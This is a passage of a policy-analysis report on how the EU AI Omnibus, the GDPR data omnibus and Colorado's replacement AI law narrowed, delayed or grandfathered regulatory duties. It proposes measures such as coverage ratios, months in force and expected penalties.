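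Existing estimates give the share of all AI systems that are high-risk, and they are rough. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the original proposal put it at 5% to 15% of AI applications. In 2023 the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in companies, assessed 106 business systems under the draft Act. It judged 18% of them high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%, so the true share in that sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Both estimates predate the final text of 2024.

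How an analyst counts undecided cases matters a great deal for simplification laws, which often claim only to clarify. In the appliedAI sample, about 19 systems were clearly high-risk and about 42 were unclear. If a clearer definition settled ten of the unclear systems as not high-risk, an analyst who had counted only the clear cases as covered would report a ratio of 1, because all 19 would still be covered. An analyst who had also counted the unclear ones would report 51/61, or 0.84, and would conclude that the clarification was a rollback.

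### Definition: "safety component"

Much of the AI in lifts, toys and medical devices is subject to the full set of high-risk duties only if it counts as a "safety component" and the product needs an outside assessment. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft guidance, written before the amendment, treated the AI Act's definition of "safety component" as the only relevant one. A change to that definition therefore affects every sector in Section A.

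Under the 2024 definition, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangered the health and safety of persons or property. The new Article 3(14) keeps both tests in the same words and adds that a component passes the first where "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to health and safety.

In recital 7, the European Parliament and Council add that the provider determines this purpose. They exclude from safety components systems intended solely for uses such as user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency or convenience. A new Article 6(1a) puts much the same exclusion into the binding text. Under Article 6(1b), however, systems whose failure would endanger health and safety are safety components even if they would otherwise be excluded.

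Lifts, which remain in Section A, show how the tests work together. An AI camera that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger has a safety purpose, so it qualifies under both versions. A system that decides which lift to send to which floor qualifies under neither, because the worst result of a failure is a long wait. A system that varies the speed of the doors to save time no longer passes the safety-function test, because its provider can truthfully call this service efficiency. But it still qualifies through the failure test if a fault could slam the doors on someone frail.

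The narrowing affects cases where the danger is indirect. For example, another system might predict wear in the lift's brakes so that the owner can plan repairs, and the provider might sell it as performance optimisation. Under the old text, an authority could argue that spotting worn brakes is a safety function whatever the provider calls it. Under the new text, the authority has to show that a failure of the software would endanger people, and the provider can reply that regular inspections would catch the wear anyway.

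Providers cannot freely choose a system's intended purpose, because the Act ties it to their instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A company that advertises a system as collision protection cannot tell the regulator that its purpose is convenience. Intention already mattered in the 2024 Act, which referred to systems "intended to be used as a safety component". The Omnibus may even have tightened the law slightly here, because Article 6(1b) does not mention intention.

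Two details suggest narrower coverage. Article 6(1b) protects "health and safety" but does not mention property. As worded, its exclusion covers a convenience system whose failure could only damage goods or buildings, although the general definition still mentions property. Article 6(1c) goes further. If a product needs an outside assessment solely because of risks other than health and safety, such as interference with radio signals, AI inside it is no longer high-risk by this route.

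Suppose a wireless smoke alarm needs an outside assessment only because of its radio parts, and an AI system in the alarm distinguishes smoke from steam. The system is clearly a safety component, and people could die if it fails. It would still not be high-risk under Annex I, because the alarm no longer meets the condition about outside assessment. Article 6(1b) does not change that, since it only determines what counts as a safety component.

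Lawmakers justify the change by saying that providers could not tell from the old definition whether their systems qualified, which risked extending the high-risk class beyond what the risk justified. The European Parliament spoke more bluntly of "narrowing down what qualifies" as a safety component when it announced the May 2026 deal. Officials of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) fear in Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* that a further restriction could exclude an AI system that brakes a forklift when someone steps in front of it. That system passes both tests under the text in force. The coverage ratio for this change is probably slightly below 1. One could estimate it by having two groups of engineers classify the same sample of components, each group using one of the texts.

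### Transfer to another law: machinery

The Omnibus moved the whole machinery sector out of the Act's direct reach. Parliament had proposed moving all twelve product laws in Section A to Section B. According to an April 2026 presidency note (Council of the EU, 2026), no member state supported so "radical" a change. The final law moved only the machinery law.

Little of the AI Act now applies directly to AI in machines beyond the rule on classification, a new article on real-world testing and some closing provisions. To replace the rest, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's "relevant" requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, record-keeping and human oversight, as well as its articles on quality management,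 log storage, post-market monitoring and serious-incident reporting. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

Fewer machines are involved than the word "machinery" suggests. AI in a machine is high-risk only if the machine needs an outside assessment, and industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, points out that the 2023 negotiations on the Machinery Regulation cut the categories that need one from 25 to six. But two of the six are safety components and machines that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to ensure safety, so much of the AI that worries the unions is probably in the group that moved. How much depends partly on whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning once it is sold.

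Lawmakers made the move to avoid double regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, gives the example of a vision system that detects people near a machine, to which both regulations could have applied. EUROGIP explains that under the sectoral approach, a manufacturer should not have to assess the AI component under one law and then the complete machine under the other. In return, the lawmakers promise in Recital 42 a level of protection "consistent with" that of the AI Act.

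The unions answer that the AI Act already dealt with duplication, as the ETUC argues in a statement that the Estonian union body EAKL republished as *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026). The Omnibus partly supports this. The lawmakers write in recital 37 that the Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", and they list three articles that let firms build AI checks into their existing risk and quality systems. Article 43(3) of the Act also makes the AI requirements part of the product's ordinary assessment for everything in Section A. A machine maker would therefore not have needed two procedures for the same product. The Omnibus still offers a real but smaller saving, because the maker has one rulebook to follow and eventually one set of standards.

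Nobody has published figures that would show whether this saving was worth the change. Before the political agreement in early May, industriAll Europe asked for evidence that keeping machinery in Section A placed a disproportionate burden on manufacturers. A contractor was still studying accident data on high-risk machinery in April 2026, according to minutes of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery (2026).

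The ETUC officials describe the time until August 2028 as a two-year "limbo". This is a weak objection under the amended calendar, because the AI Act's duties for lifts and toys also begin only on 2 August 2028. Until then, workers next to machines have no fewer AI-specific protections than people who use other Annex I products. EUROGIP notes that the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements also apply from 20 January 2027.

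Their objection becomes much stronger if the Commission is late. The duties for lifts will take effect automatically on 2 August 2028, but those for machinery will take effect only if the Commission has written them and neither Parliament nor the Council has objected. The Omnibus lets manufacturers rely on AI Act standards in the meantime, but, as the ETUC officials argue, a standard can show how to meet a legal requirement and cannot replace a missing one.

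The list of duties to be carried over also omits Article 26, which binds deployers. Under that article, employers must inform workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system at the workplace, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it runs. The article no longer applies directly to AI safety components in machinery, and the Omnibus does not require the Commission to put an equivalent into the machinery rules. Other worker-protection laws may require some of the same things. Unless they cover all of it, some protection is lost even if a delegated act carries over the listed articles in full.

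In *The AI Omnibus*, AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society organisation, raises the wider objection that AI in machines can also set the pace of work, allocate tasks and monitor workers, creating risks to fundamental rights that machinery law was not designed for. Annex III partly addresses this by separately covering systems that monitor workers or allocate tasks based on their behaviour. It is less clear what happens if one system both stops a machine when a worker comes too close and rates how fast that worker moves. For Section A products, the Omnibus specifies which assessment procedure to follow when a system falls under both annexes, but it contains no such rule for Section B.

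The coverage ratio for machinery is therefore 0 if we count only the AI Act's direct duties, and currently unknown if we include the machinery rules. An analyst should report it as pending. Once the Commission publishes its draft, anyone can check whether each of the AI Act's duties for machines has a counterpart that is as strict and covers the same machines.

### Equivalence clauses: Article 2(13)

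For the product laws that stayed in Section A, the new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit specific AI Act duties for Annex I systems. It can do so only if the product law protects at least as well as the duty concerned and the limitation does not reduce the overall level of protection. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify which systems and duties this affects, and under what conditions.

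Under Article 2(13), the Commission must identify an equivalent rule before any duty can be limited. In the machinery transfer, the AI Act's duties were removed first and the replacement is to follow. If the Commission is slow under Article 2(13), a maker of medical devices may have to comply with two overlapping sets of rules, whereas a delay with machinery leaves workers without the protection. Someone who wanted to simplify the law while keeping protection the same would prefer the Article 2(13) order.

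The product law has to match the AI Act on "health, safety or fundamental rights", and it is unclear whether matching it on one of these is enough. The second condition could prevent a one-sided match, but it refers to the "overall" level of protection, which might allow a gain in one area to offset a loss in another. If a toy-safety law had stricter rules on physical hazards than the AI Act but no rule on whether a talking toy understands children with different accents equally well, a lenient reader could call the overall level unchanged. Comparing the laws duty by duty and hazard by hazard keeps a gain in one area from hiding a loss in another. The laws are not equivalent on a duty if a system that violates the AI Act's requirement could still comply with the product law.

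Even official descriptions state the standard too loosely. A Council press release on the final adoption, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) republished as *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the mechanism as a response to product laws with "similar" AI requirements. The regulation requires equivalent rules, and rules that are only similar can protect people less well.

The Commission objected to the deadline in a statement included in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It was "deeply concerned" that a fixed date could turn the mechanism into a one-time exercise, although new overlaps will appear whenever lawmakers add AI rules to product laws. The Commission's power to adopt the acts runs for five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, so the deadline may be less final than it feared. The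 date also makes measurement harder, because the Commission has to judge equivalence a year before the high-risk duties apply to any of these products. It can therefore compare only the texts, with no experience of how either set of rules works in practice.

Until the Commission adopts a delegated act, the coverage ratio for Article 2(13) is exactly 1.

### Firm size

Relief based on company size is easy to find in a legal text but can be misread. Under the 2024 Act, only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, could use simplified compliance for parts of the quality management duty. A quality management system is the internal procedures a provider uses to check its own design, testing and corrections. The Omnibus extended this option to all small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which can have up to 249 employees. It kept a condition that excludes firms with partner or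 linked enterprises, so a corporate group cannot benefit by putting its AI product into a small subsidiary.

Small mid-caps, which can have up to 749 employees, did not get that option. They may now use the simplified technical documentation form that was previously only for SMEs. Notified bodies, which carry out outside assessments, must accept it. Small mid-caps also get lower maximum fines. Article 17 now names both SMEs and small mid-caps in its rule that a provider's quality management should be proportionate to its size.

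The high-risk rules still cover all of these firms. The form for technical documentation still has to contain every element the Act lists, and Article 17 still requires "the degree of rigour and the level of protection" needed for compliance. The Commission's guidelines on simplified quality management must not affect the level of protection either. The coverage ratio is 1 for the duty to have a quality management system and below 1 only for the duty to have a full one. In the bookkeeping formula, it is cleaner to leave coverage unchanged and lower the level for these firms by an amount that depends on the guidelines.

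The case for relief is that much of the work in writing procedures is the same for 30 employees as for 3,000, so a small firm's cost per product is higher. The lawmakers also wanted to soften the jump in obligations when a firm outgrows the SME definition. But raising a threshold mostly moves that jump, which for the documentation form now comes at a higher headcount.

The argument against basing relief on company size is that size is a poor guide to how many people a provider's product affects. In recital 6 the lawmakers note that most companies in the Union are SMEs, but that does not show how many people their products reach. A company with 40 employees can sell credit-scoring software to banks with millions of customers. It may also need written procedures more than a large company does, because it is less likely to have a separate testing team to catch mistakes. If the aim is to relieve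 firms whose products pose little risk, a threshold based on the number of people affected would suit that aim better than one based on headcount, although it would be harder to check.

### Personal data in the data omnibus

A definition affects coverage most when every duty in a law depends on it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies only to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. The data omnibus proposed to make this definition depend on who holds the data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if someone else could.

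Suppose a hospital replaces the names in its patient records with codes, keeps the key and passes the records to a software company. The records remain personal data for the hospital. Under the proposal, they would not be personal data for the company if it had no realistic way to identify the patients. The company would then have no GDPR duties for those records, such as having a legal basis to use them or reporting their theft to a data protection authority. To detect this loss of coverage, we need to count copies or organisations with duties, because every record is still personal data for the hospital. Copies matter to patients because a thief may steal one and match it with other data.

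It is disputed whether the revised GDPR definition would have narrowed the law. According to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the Commission argued that it was taking account of Court of Justice rulings on data stripped of direct identifiers. If the Court already reads the existing definition this way, the ratio between the two texts is close to 1. France's position was close to the Commission's, but it welcomed keeping the current definition "as interpreted" in the Court's latest case law, according to Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), a collection of member states' comments.

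*Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, lists the deletion of the change among the measures that preserve core safeguards, but warns that a recital added in its place could still encourage too broad an interpretation. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) takes the opposite side, complaining that authorities had turned the GDPR into a "law of everything". Neither side has an official figure to rely on. Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (netzpolitik.org, 2026) notes that the Commission proposed the package without a comprehensive impact assessment.

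The Council presidency dropped the change in a draft of 20 February 2026, and a compromise of 21 May also left it out. On 21 October the member states agreed a negotiating position that keeps the GDPR's definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). In Parliament, members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to the privacy group noyb (*Ranking*, 2026). The final text depends on negotiations between the two institutions.

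In late 2026, the coverage ratio for personal data is 1 under the law in force. Judging by the definition alone, it would also be 1 under the Council's text. Only the Commission's version might lower it. A tally of how simplification has changed protection should exclude that version unless negotiators restore it.

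## Deadlines: postponement, grandfathering and grace periods

A rule with a coverage ratio of 1 still protects nobody until it begins to apply, so a legislature can weaken it by changing dates alone. A deadline shift moves the day from which a duty applies. A grace period gives certain firms extra time that ends on a fixed day. Grandfathering exempts what was already on the market when the duty begins, often with no end date. The AI Omnibus contains all three, but the lawmakers' labels do not reliably distinguish them. In recital 39, they call the exemption for older high-risk systems a "grace period", although for most of those systems it never ends.

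### The amended calendar

| Duty | Date under the 2024 text | Date now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months later |
| High-risk duties, Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months later |
| Marking AI output, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months later |
| Marking AI output, newer systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
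| Member states' regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months later |
| Bans on AI for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images | None | 2 December 2026 | New |

The marking duty in Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to make its output recognisable as artificial by technical means. In regulatory sandboxes, firms develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. The new bans tighten the rules and, as the law firm Cooley (2026) notes, do not exempt systems already on the market. The duties on general-purpose models kept their start date of August 2025, and most of Article 50, including the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, began on schedule in August 2026.

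The lawmakers postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Some duties on high-risk systems are in other chapters, such as post-market monitoring in Article 72, and formally kept the general date of 2 August 2026. But Section 1 contains the rules that make a system high-risk. On the most natural reading, no system is high-risk until those rules apply, so the monitoring duty covers no systems before December 2027. An analyst who read only the list of dates would record the duty as in force from August 2026.

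### Counting months in force

The measure for a deadline shift is

time in force = months in which the duty applies / months in the window,

where the window is the period over which one compares the two versions of the law. The time factor in the bookkeeping formula, T₁/T₀, is the new value divided by the old one. The length of the window cancels out of that division, but it still determines how many months each version gets.

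| Duty | Window | Months under the 2024 text | Months now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III | August 2026 to August 2029 | 36 | 20 | −44% |
| Annex III | August 2026 to August 2036 | 120 | 104 | −13% |
| Annex I | August 2026 to August 2029 | 24 | 12 | −50% |
| Annex I | August 2026 to August 2036 | 108 | 96 | −11% |

Within the three-year window, the Annex I duties lose fewer months than the Annex III duties (12 against 16) but a larger share of the months they would have been in force. The Annex I duties were due to start a year into the window, so a 12-month delay removes half of their 24 months, while the Annex III duties lose 44%. An error of one month also matters in a window this short. Raposo gives the Annex III delay as 17 months instead of 16, which would raise the loss from 44% to 47%.

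The same delay is a smaller percentage of a longer window. An analyst should therefore publish the months lost, here 16 for Annex III and 12 for Annex I, next to any percentage, and give a reason for the window. One reason to end it in August 2029 is that Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to report on the evaluation and review of the whole Act by 2 August 2029, a date the Omnibus did not change. By then the high-risk rules will have applied for 20 months under Annex III and 12 under Annex I, compared with 36 and 24 under the 2024 calendar. Another evaluation, which includes the effectiveness of supervision, is due by 2 August 2028, when the Annex III duties will have applied for eight months and the Annex I duties will be starting that day. The delay therefore also leaves the Commission with less evidence about whether the rules work.

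The measure gives every month equal weight, which is wrong if the use of AI is growing. Suppose the number of people whom high-risk systems assess doubles every year. The first 16 months then contain 22% of all the assessments in the three years, so the loss per person assessed is about half the loss measured by calendar time. There is no reliable count of high-risk systems, so the actual growth rate is unknown, but whenever use is rising, a delay at the start affects a smaller share of assessments than of months.

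### Would the duties have worked in 2026?

All these figures compare the new law with the old law as written. The lawmakers instead compared it with what would have happened in practice, arguing that the duties could not have taken proper effect in August 2026. If authorities would not have enforced the Annex III duties before August 2027, the old law would have led to 24 months of enforced duties by August 2029, compared with 20 under the new law. On that baseline, the loss falls from 44% to 17%.

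That calculation assumes that the authorities will be ready on 2 December 2027. Suppose instead that they need about a year after any start date, because governments hire inspectors and companies hire compliance staff only once a duty is in force. Enforcement would then begin in December 2028 and cover 8 months of the window, a loss of 67% against the same 24-month baseline.

The practical loss from the delay therefore depends mainly on whether the authorities keep preparing at the same pace or slow down because the deadline has moved. If they were simply slow and keep the same pace, the extra time lets them catch up and little is lost. If the approaching deadline was what made them work, their preparations are delayed too. The 17% figure is the favourable case. Firms that would have complied in August 2026 without waiting for an inspector bring the loss closer to the 44% on paper.

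### When a delay becomes an exemption

Counting the months that duties are in force does not capture the full effect of a delay, because some systems may never have to comply. Article 111(2) exempts systems that were on the market before the start date, unless their designs change significantly afterwards, so a system that goes on sale during a delay can escape the duties permanently. Raposo's view that the Omnibus only bought time overlooks this effect.

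The 2024 Act already contained the exemption, but the Omnibus changed its cut-off, as the two wordings in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* show. The old text exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, whichever annex they fell under. The new text uses "the date of application of Chapter III", so the cut-off for Annex III systems moves 16 months later, as do the duties.

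The exemption cut-off moves further for Annex I systems. Their duties were to begin in August 2027, but only systems launched before August 2026 were exempt. A lift maker that launched an AI door sensor in January 2027 would have had to comply seven months later. The cut-off is now 2 August 2028, so the sensor is exempt. The duties moved by 12 months and the cut-off by 24, so an analyst who assumed that both had moved by 12 months would miss half of the newly exempt products.

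The wording leaves some doubt because Chapter III has no single date of application. One section has applied since August 2025, and the high-risk duties start on two different dates. Giving each group of systems its own cut-off date fits the text best. If a court instead used December 2027 as the cut-off for both groups, the Annex I cut-off would have moved by 16 months.

An invented case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose providers launch 10 new types of Annex III system every month. Over the 16 months of delay that makes 160 types, all of which the old law would have covered and the new law exempts. If providers significantly redesign 2% of the exempt types each month from December 2027, the number still exempt after *t* months is

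160 × 0.98ᵗ,

which gives about 77 after three years. Nearly half of the types that benefited from a 16-month delay would still be outside the law at the end of 2030.

One can also add up the time each type is on the market without having to meet the duties. During the delay, the 160 types are on the market for an average of eight months each, or 1,280 type-months. The types that remain exempt add about 4,100 type-months in the three years after the duties begin. In this example, the exemption removes more than three times as much protection as the delay, and a count of the months the duties are in force would not include that loss.

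Older systems add to the total. Suppose another 300 types were on sale before August 2026, and providers redesigned them at the same rate. About 83 of them would have lost their exemption through a redesign before December 2027 under the old cut-off, but they would keep it under the new one, because only a redesign after the cut-off ends the exemption.

The result depends heavily on the redesign rate, which has no published figure. At 1% a month, 111 of the 160 types would remain exempt after three years, and at 5% only 25 would. AI products change quickly, so the higher rates seem more likely. An authority could estimate the rate by sampling exempt systems once a year and checking their version histories.

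### Units, types and significant changes

According to recital 39, the exemption covers a "type and model" and depends on when its first unit reached the market. Later units may go on sale without additional obligations as long as the design stays the same. A provider that sells one copy of a credit-scoring tool in November 2027 can thus sell a thousand more under the exemption in 2031. The number of exempt types can fall while the number of people they assess rises.

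The lawmakers present this as a clarification. The Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines placing on the market as the first making available of "an AI system", which could mean a type of system or a single copy. EU product law usually applies to each unit separately. On that reading, only the copies customers already had would have been exempt, and every later sale would have had to comply. In the recital, the lawmakers chose the reading that exempts more systems. That choice has a practical defence, because the concept of a unit makes little sense for software that thousands of customers use over the internet.

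The exemption also covers the users of a system, because Article 111(2) uses the term "operators", which the Act defines to include deployers. Under the AI Act, an employer that uses an exempt tool to rank applicants does not have to assign a competent person to oversee it. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, as does product-safety law for Annex I products.

How easily a system loses its exemption depends on what counts as a significant change. A recital in the 2024 Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, equates this with a "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. But an exempt system need never have had a conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the requirements. A strict authority could argue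 that the provider therefore foresaw no changes, so any change affecting compliance counts. A provider could argue that the test has no starting point and that the authority must show a more drastic change. The strict reading seems better, since the looser one could make the exemption almost impossible to lose.

A change of purpose raises a similar problem. The 2024 recital mentions changes in "design or intended purpose", while Article 111(2) and recital 39 mention only design. Suppose a provider starts selling an unchanged recruitment tool for choosing which employees to dismiss. Under the definition of substantial modification, this should end the exemption, but a provider could cite recital 39 to argue that it doesn't.

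The 2024 lawmakers had good reason to grandfather existing systems, since they wanted to avoid disrupting the market and to let people keep using the ones they had already bought. If a maker no longer finds a diagnostic tool worth certifying, a hospital cannot easily replace it. But the rule also changes incentives. A provider that discovers its ranking software disadvantages older applicants may hesitate to rebuild it if that would trigger the full set of duties. Another provider may rush an unfinished product onto the market in November 2027. Customers such as large companies and banks may well insist on compliant systems, which would weaken both incentives.

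The Act's other transitional rules have end dates. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The extra time for marking ended on 2 December 2026. To prevent disruption without creating permanent exemptions, a legislature can give existing systems several years to comply.

### The 2030 date for public authorities

The Act does this for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. Cooley's summary of the Omnibus wrongly lists this as a deferral from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2030. The 2024 wording of Article 111(2) already contained the 2030 date, so an analyst who copied the entry would add a 48-month postponement that never happened.

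The date also has a narrower meaning than the summary suggests, because it limits the exemption only for public-sector systems that were on the market before the cut-off. The 2024 lawmakers justified this limit by "public accountability". A system that first goes on sale after the cut-off gets no extra time.

Moving the cut-off nevertheless let more systems use the 2030 date. For example, under the 2024 text, software that scores applications for housing benefit and was first supplied to a city in October 2026 would have had to comply from the first day. Now its provider and the city have 46 months, until August 2030. The 2030 date therefore counts as a change made by the Omnibus only for systems launched between the old cut-off and the new one.

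### Testing the missing-standards argument

The standards were late, as the lawmakers said, but they are voluntary, and providers can comply without them. Under Annex IV of the Act, a provider that has not applied the standards must describe in its technical documentation how it met the requirements. This costs more and leaves the provider less sure that it complies. A small vendor, for example, would have to decide for itself what level of accuracy is appropriate, and an authority might disagree two years later. Companies in other fields do comply this way, however.

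Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of biometric systems may assess their own products only if they apply harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they need an outside assessment by a notified body. The lawmakers note in recital 2 that member states were late in setting up the system for these assessments, so some providers might have had no lawful way to sell. Providers of recruitment or credit-scoring software assess their own products with or without standards. The lack of standards is therefore a much stronger reason to delay the duties for biometric systems than for the rest of Annex III.

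Some postponed duties hardly depend on technical standards. For example, an employer needs no specification to tell its workers that it is about to use a high-risk system on them. Lawmakers could have let such duties begin in August 2026. However, they would have had to decide which duties could apply on their own, and deployers depend on providers to classify systems and supply instructions. This is a fair objection to an early start for the duty to monitor a system according to its instructions. It is a weaker objection for the duty to inform workers, because an employer knows whether it uses software to rank them.

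The Commission had proposed to tie the start of the duties to the standards. The duties would have begun a set time after it confirmed that adequate support was available, and no later than the dates that are now law. Parliament and the Council kept only those latest dates, so the Annex III duties will wait until December 2027 even if the remaining standards arrive early that year. In return, firms get a date they can plan for. Fixed dates also remove an incentive to delay the standards, which the Commission's version would have given to anyone who preferred later duties.

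Anyone can test the argument for the delay over the next two years by counting the standards whose references appear in the Official Journal, since a standard gives the presumption of conformity only from that point. If most of the high-risk requirements have such a standard by the spring of 2027, the delay was longer than the argument required. If few do by December 2027, the same reasoning would support a second postponement, and the first will have achieved little. The standards bodies have already missed two deadlines, which is a reason to doubt that the standards will be ready in time.

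To judge this before the deadline, outsiders need to see how the work is going. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 for more openness about how the standards are made.

### Postponement in US courts

In *Clean Air Council v. Pruitt* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that an order delaying a rule's effective date amounts to amending or revoking the rule, so the agency needs legal authority for it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had suspended parts of a rule on methane leaks from new oil and gas installations for 90 days while it reconsidered the rule. Environmental groups challenged the suspension, and the EPA argued unsuccessfully that the courts could not review it because it was temporary.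 The EPA had relied on a power that applies only when objectors had no chance to raise their points in the original consultation. The court found that they had had that chance, and struck down the suspension.

A year later, in *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA* (2018), the same court struck down a 20-month delay of a rule meant to prevent accidents at chemical plants. The Clean Air Act allows the EPA to suspend a rule for up to three months while it reconsiders, and the court held that the agency could not use its general rulemaking power to get around that limit. The court also faulted the agency for not adequately explaining why it now discounted the safety benefits it had found when it adopted the rule.

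Neither decision implies that the EU acted unlawfully, because the EPA is an agency that exceeded the powers Congress had given it, whereas Parliament and the Council are legislators who amended their own law by the ordinary procedure. The court's classification of delays is still relevant to the EU. It treated a 90-day suspension as a substantive change that needed its own justification, while the Commission made no separate impact assessment of amendments that included a delay of up to 16 months.

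The chemical rule also shows that winning in court can achieve little. In late 2019 the EPA repealed most of the rule's accident-prevention requirements, this time through full rulemaking. Many had compliance dates in 2021, so the repeal came before any plant had to meet them.

### Colorado: from a short delay to a different law

Colorado went through the same sequence with an AI law. In May 2024 it became the first US state to pass a comprehensive one, covering systems that make or substantially influence decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. The law required reasonable care from developers and deployers, as well as annual impact assessments, and was to take effect on 1 February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it, but in 2025 lawmakers could agree only to postpone it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's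 *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

In a special session in August 2025, the Colorado General Assembly passed *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), which postponed the deadline from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The bill's official title refers to measures "to increase transparency for algorithmic systems", although the bill only moved the date. Someone who coded laws by their titles would have counted it as a tightening.

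On 27 April 2026, before the new date arrived, a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law. Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged it on constitutional grounds, and the US Department of Justice had joined xAI's side (McDermott Will & Schulte, *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, 2026). On 1 May, lawmakers introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which Polis signed on 14 May.

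Colorado's replacement AI law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026). The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Not every change loosens the law, since the state must now write detailed rules, which was optional before, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) objects that the new law removes many important safety and testing requirements. Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the new law, told reporters that the 2024 version had been "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

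The months-in-force measure gives very different results depending on when an analyst applies it. After the 2025 postponement, an analyst looking at the three years from February 2026 would have counted the duty of care as in force for 31 of the 36 months, a loss of 14%. After the 2026 session, the count is zero. The disclosure duties, in their new form, begin on 1 January 2027 and will be in force for 25 of those months, unless xAI's lawsuit delays them. The loss is smaller against the baseline of practice, because the court order had already stopped the state from enforcing the 2024 law.

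A postponed duty may therefore never begin. An estimate can allow for this by multiplying the months in force by the probability that the duty survives until its new date. If there were a 20% chance that EU lawmakers repealed the Annex III duties before December 2027, the expected time in force by August 2029 would fall from 20 months to 16, and the loss would rise from 44% to 56%. The 20% is invented, and one state's history is too little evidence for a better figure. But the probability is not zero, and it is higher for a duty that has not yet begun than for one already in force, because firms have not yet paid to comply and nobody has yet benefited.

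Colorado chose a stricter design than the EU on one point. Its new law applies to decisions made on or after its start date, regardless of the software's age, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). A landlord who bought a tenant-screening tool in 2025 must therefore meet the law's duties when he turns down a tenant in January 2027. If the EU had also tied deployers' duties to the date of the decision, employers using any of the 160 exempt types in the invented example would have to oversee them from December 2027.

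## Enforcement: inspections, penalties and capacity

Once a duty applies, its force depends on what happens to firms that ignore it. Legal texts set out an authority's powers but seldom show how it uses them, so the enforcement factor in the bookkeeping formula has to come from other evidence.

### The expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people decide whether to break a law much as they decide on a purchase, by comparing the gain with the likely price. For a firm that thinks only about money, that price is

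expected penalty = chance of being caught and fined × size of the fine.

Suppose a duty costs a company €30,000 a year and the fine for ignoring it is €2 million. If the company has a 1 in 200 chance each year of being caught and fined, the expected penalty is €10,000, so breaking the rule is cheaper than complying. At 1 in 50, the expected penalty is €40,000 and complying is cheaper. The break-even chance is 30,000 / 2,000,000, which is 1.5% or about 1 in 67. If an authority cuts enforcement so that the chance falls from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200, the company no longer saves money by complying, even though the law has not changed.

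The chance that a firm is caught and fined for a breach is the product of the inspection, detection and fining rates. For example, if an authority inspects a tenth of firms each year, its inspectors notice the breach in half of those inspections, and a tenth of the breaches they notice end in a fine, the chance is 1 in 200 a year. If the authority instead fined four in ten of the breaches they notice, the chance would rise to 1 in 50 with no extra inspections.

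Becker's reasoning also supports genuine simplification. If a simpler procedure cuts the cost of the duty from €30,000 to €8,000, complying becomes cheaper than the expected penalty of €10,000, so compliance can rise with the same number of inspectors. A rollback can also raise compliance, because a weaker duty is cheaper to obey. A rising compliance rate alone therefore does not show that protection has held.

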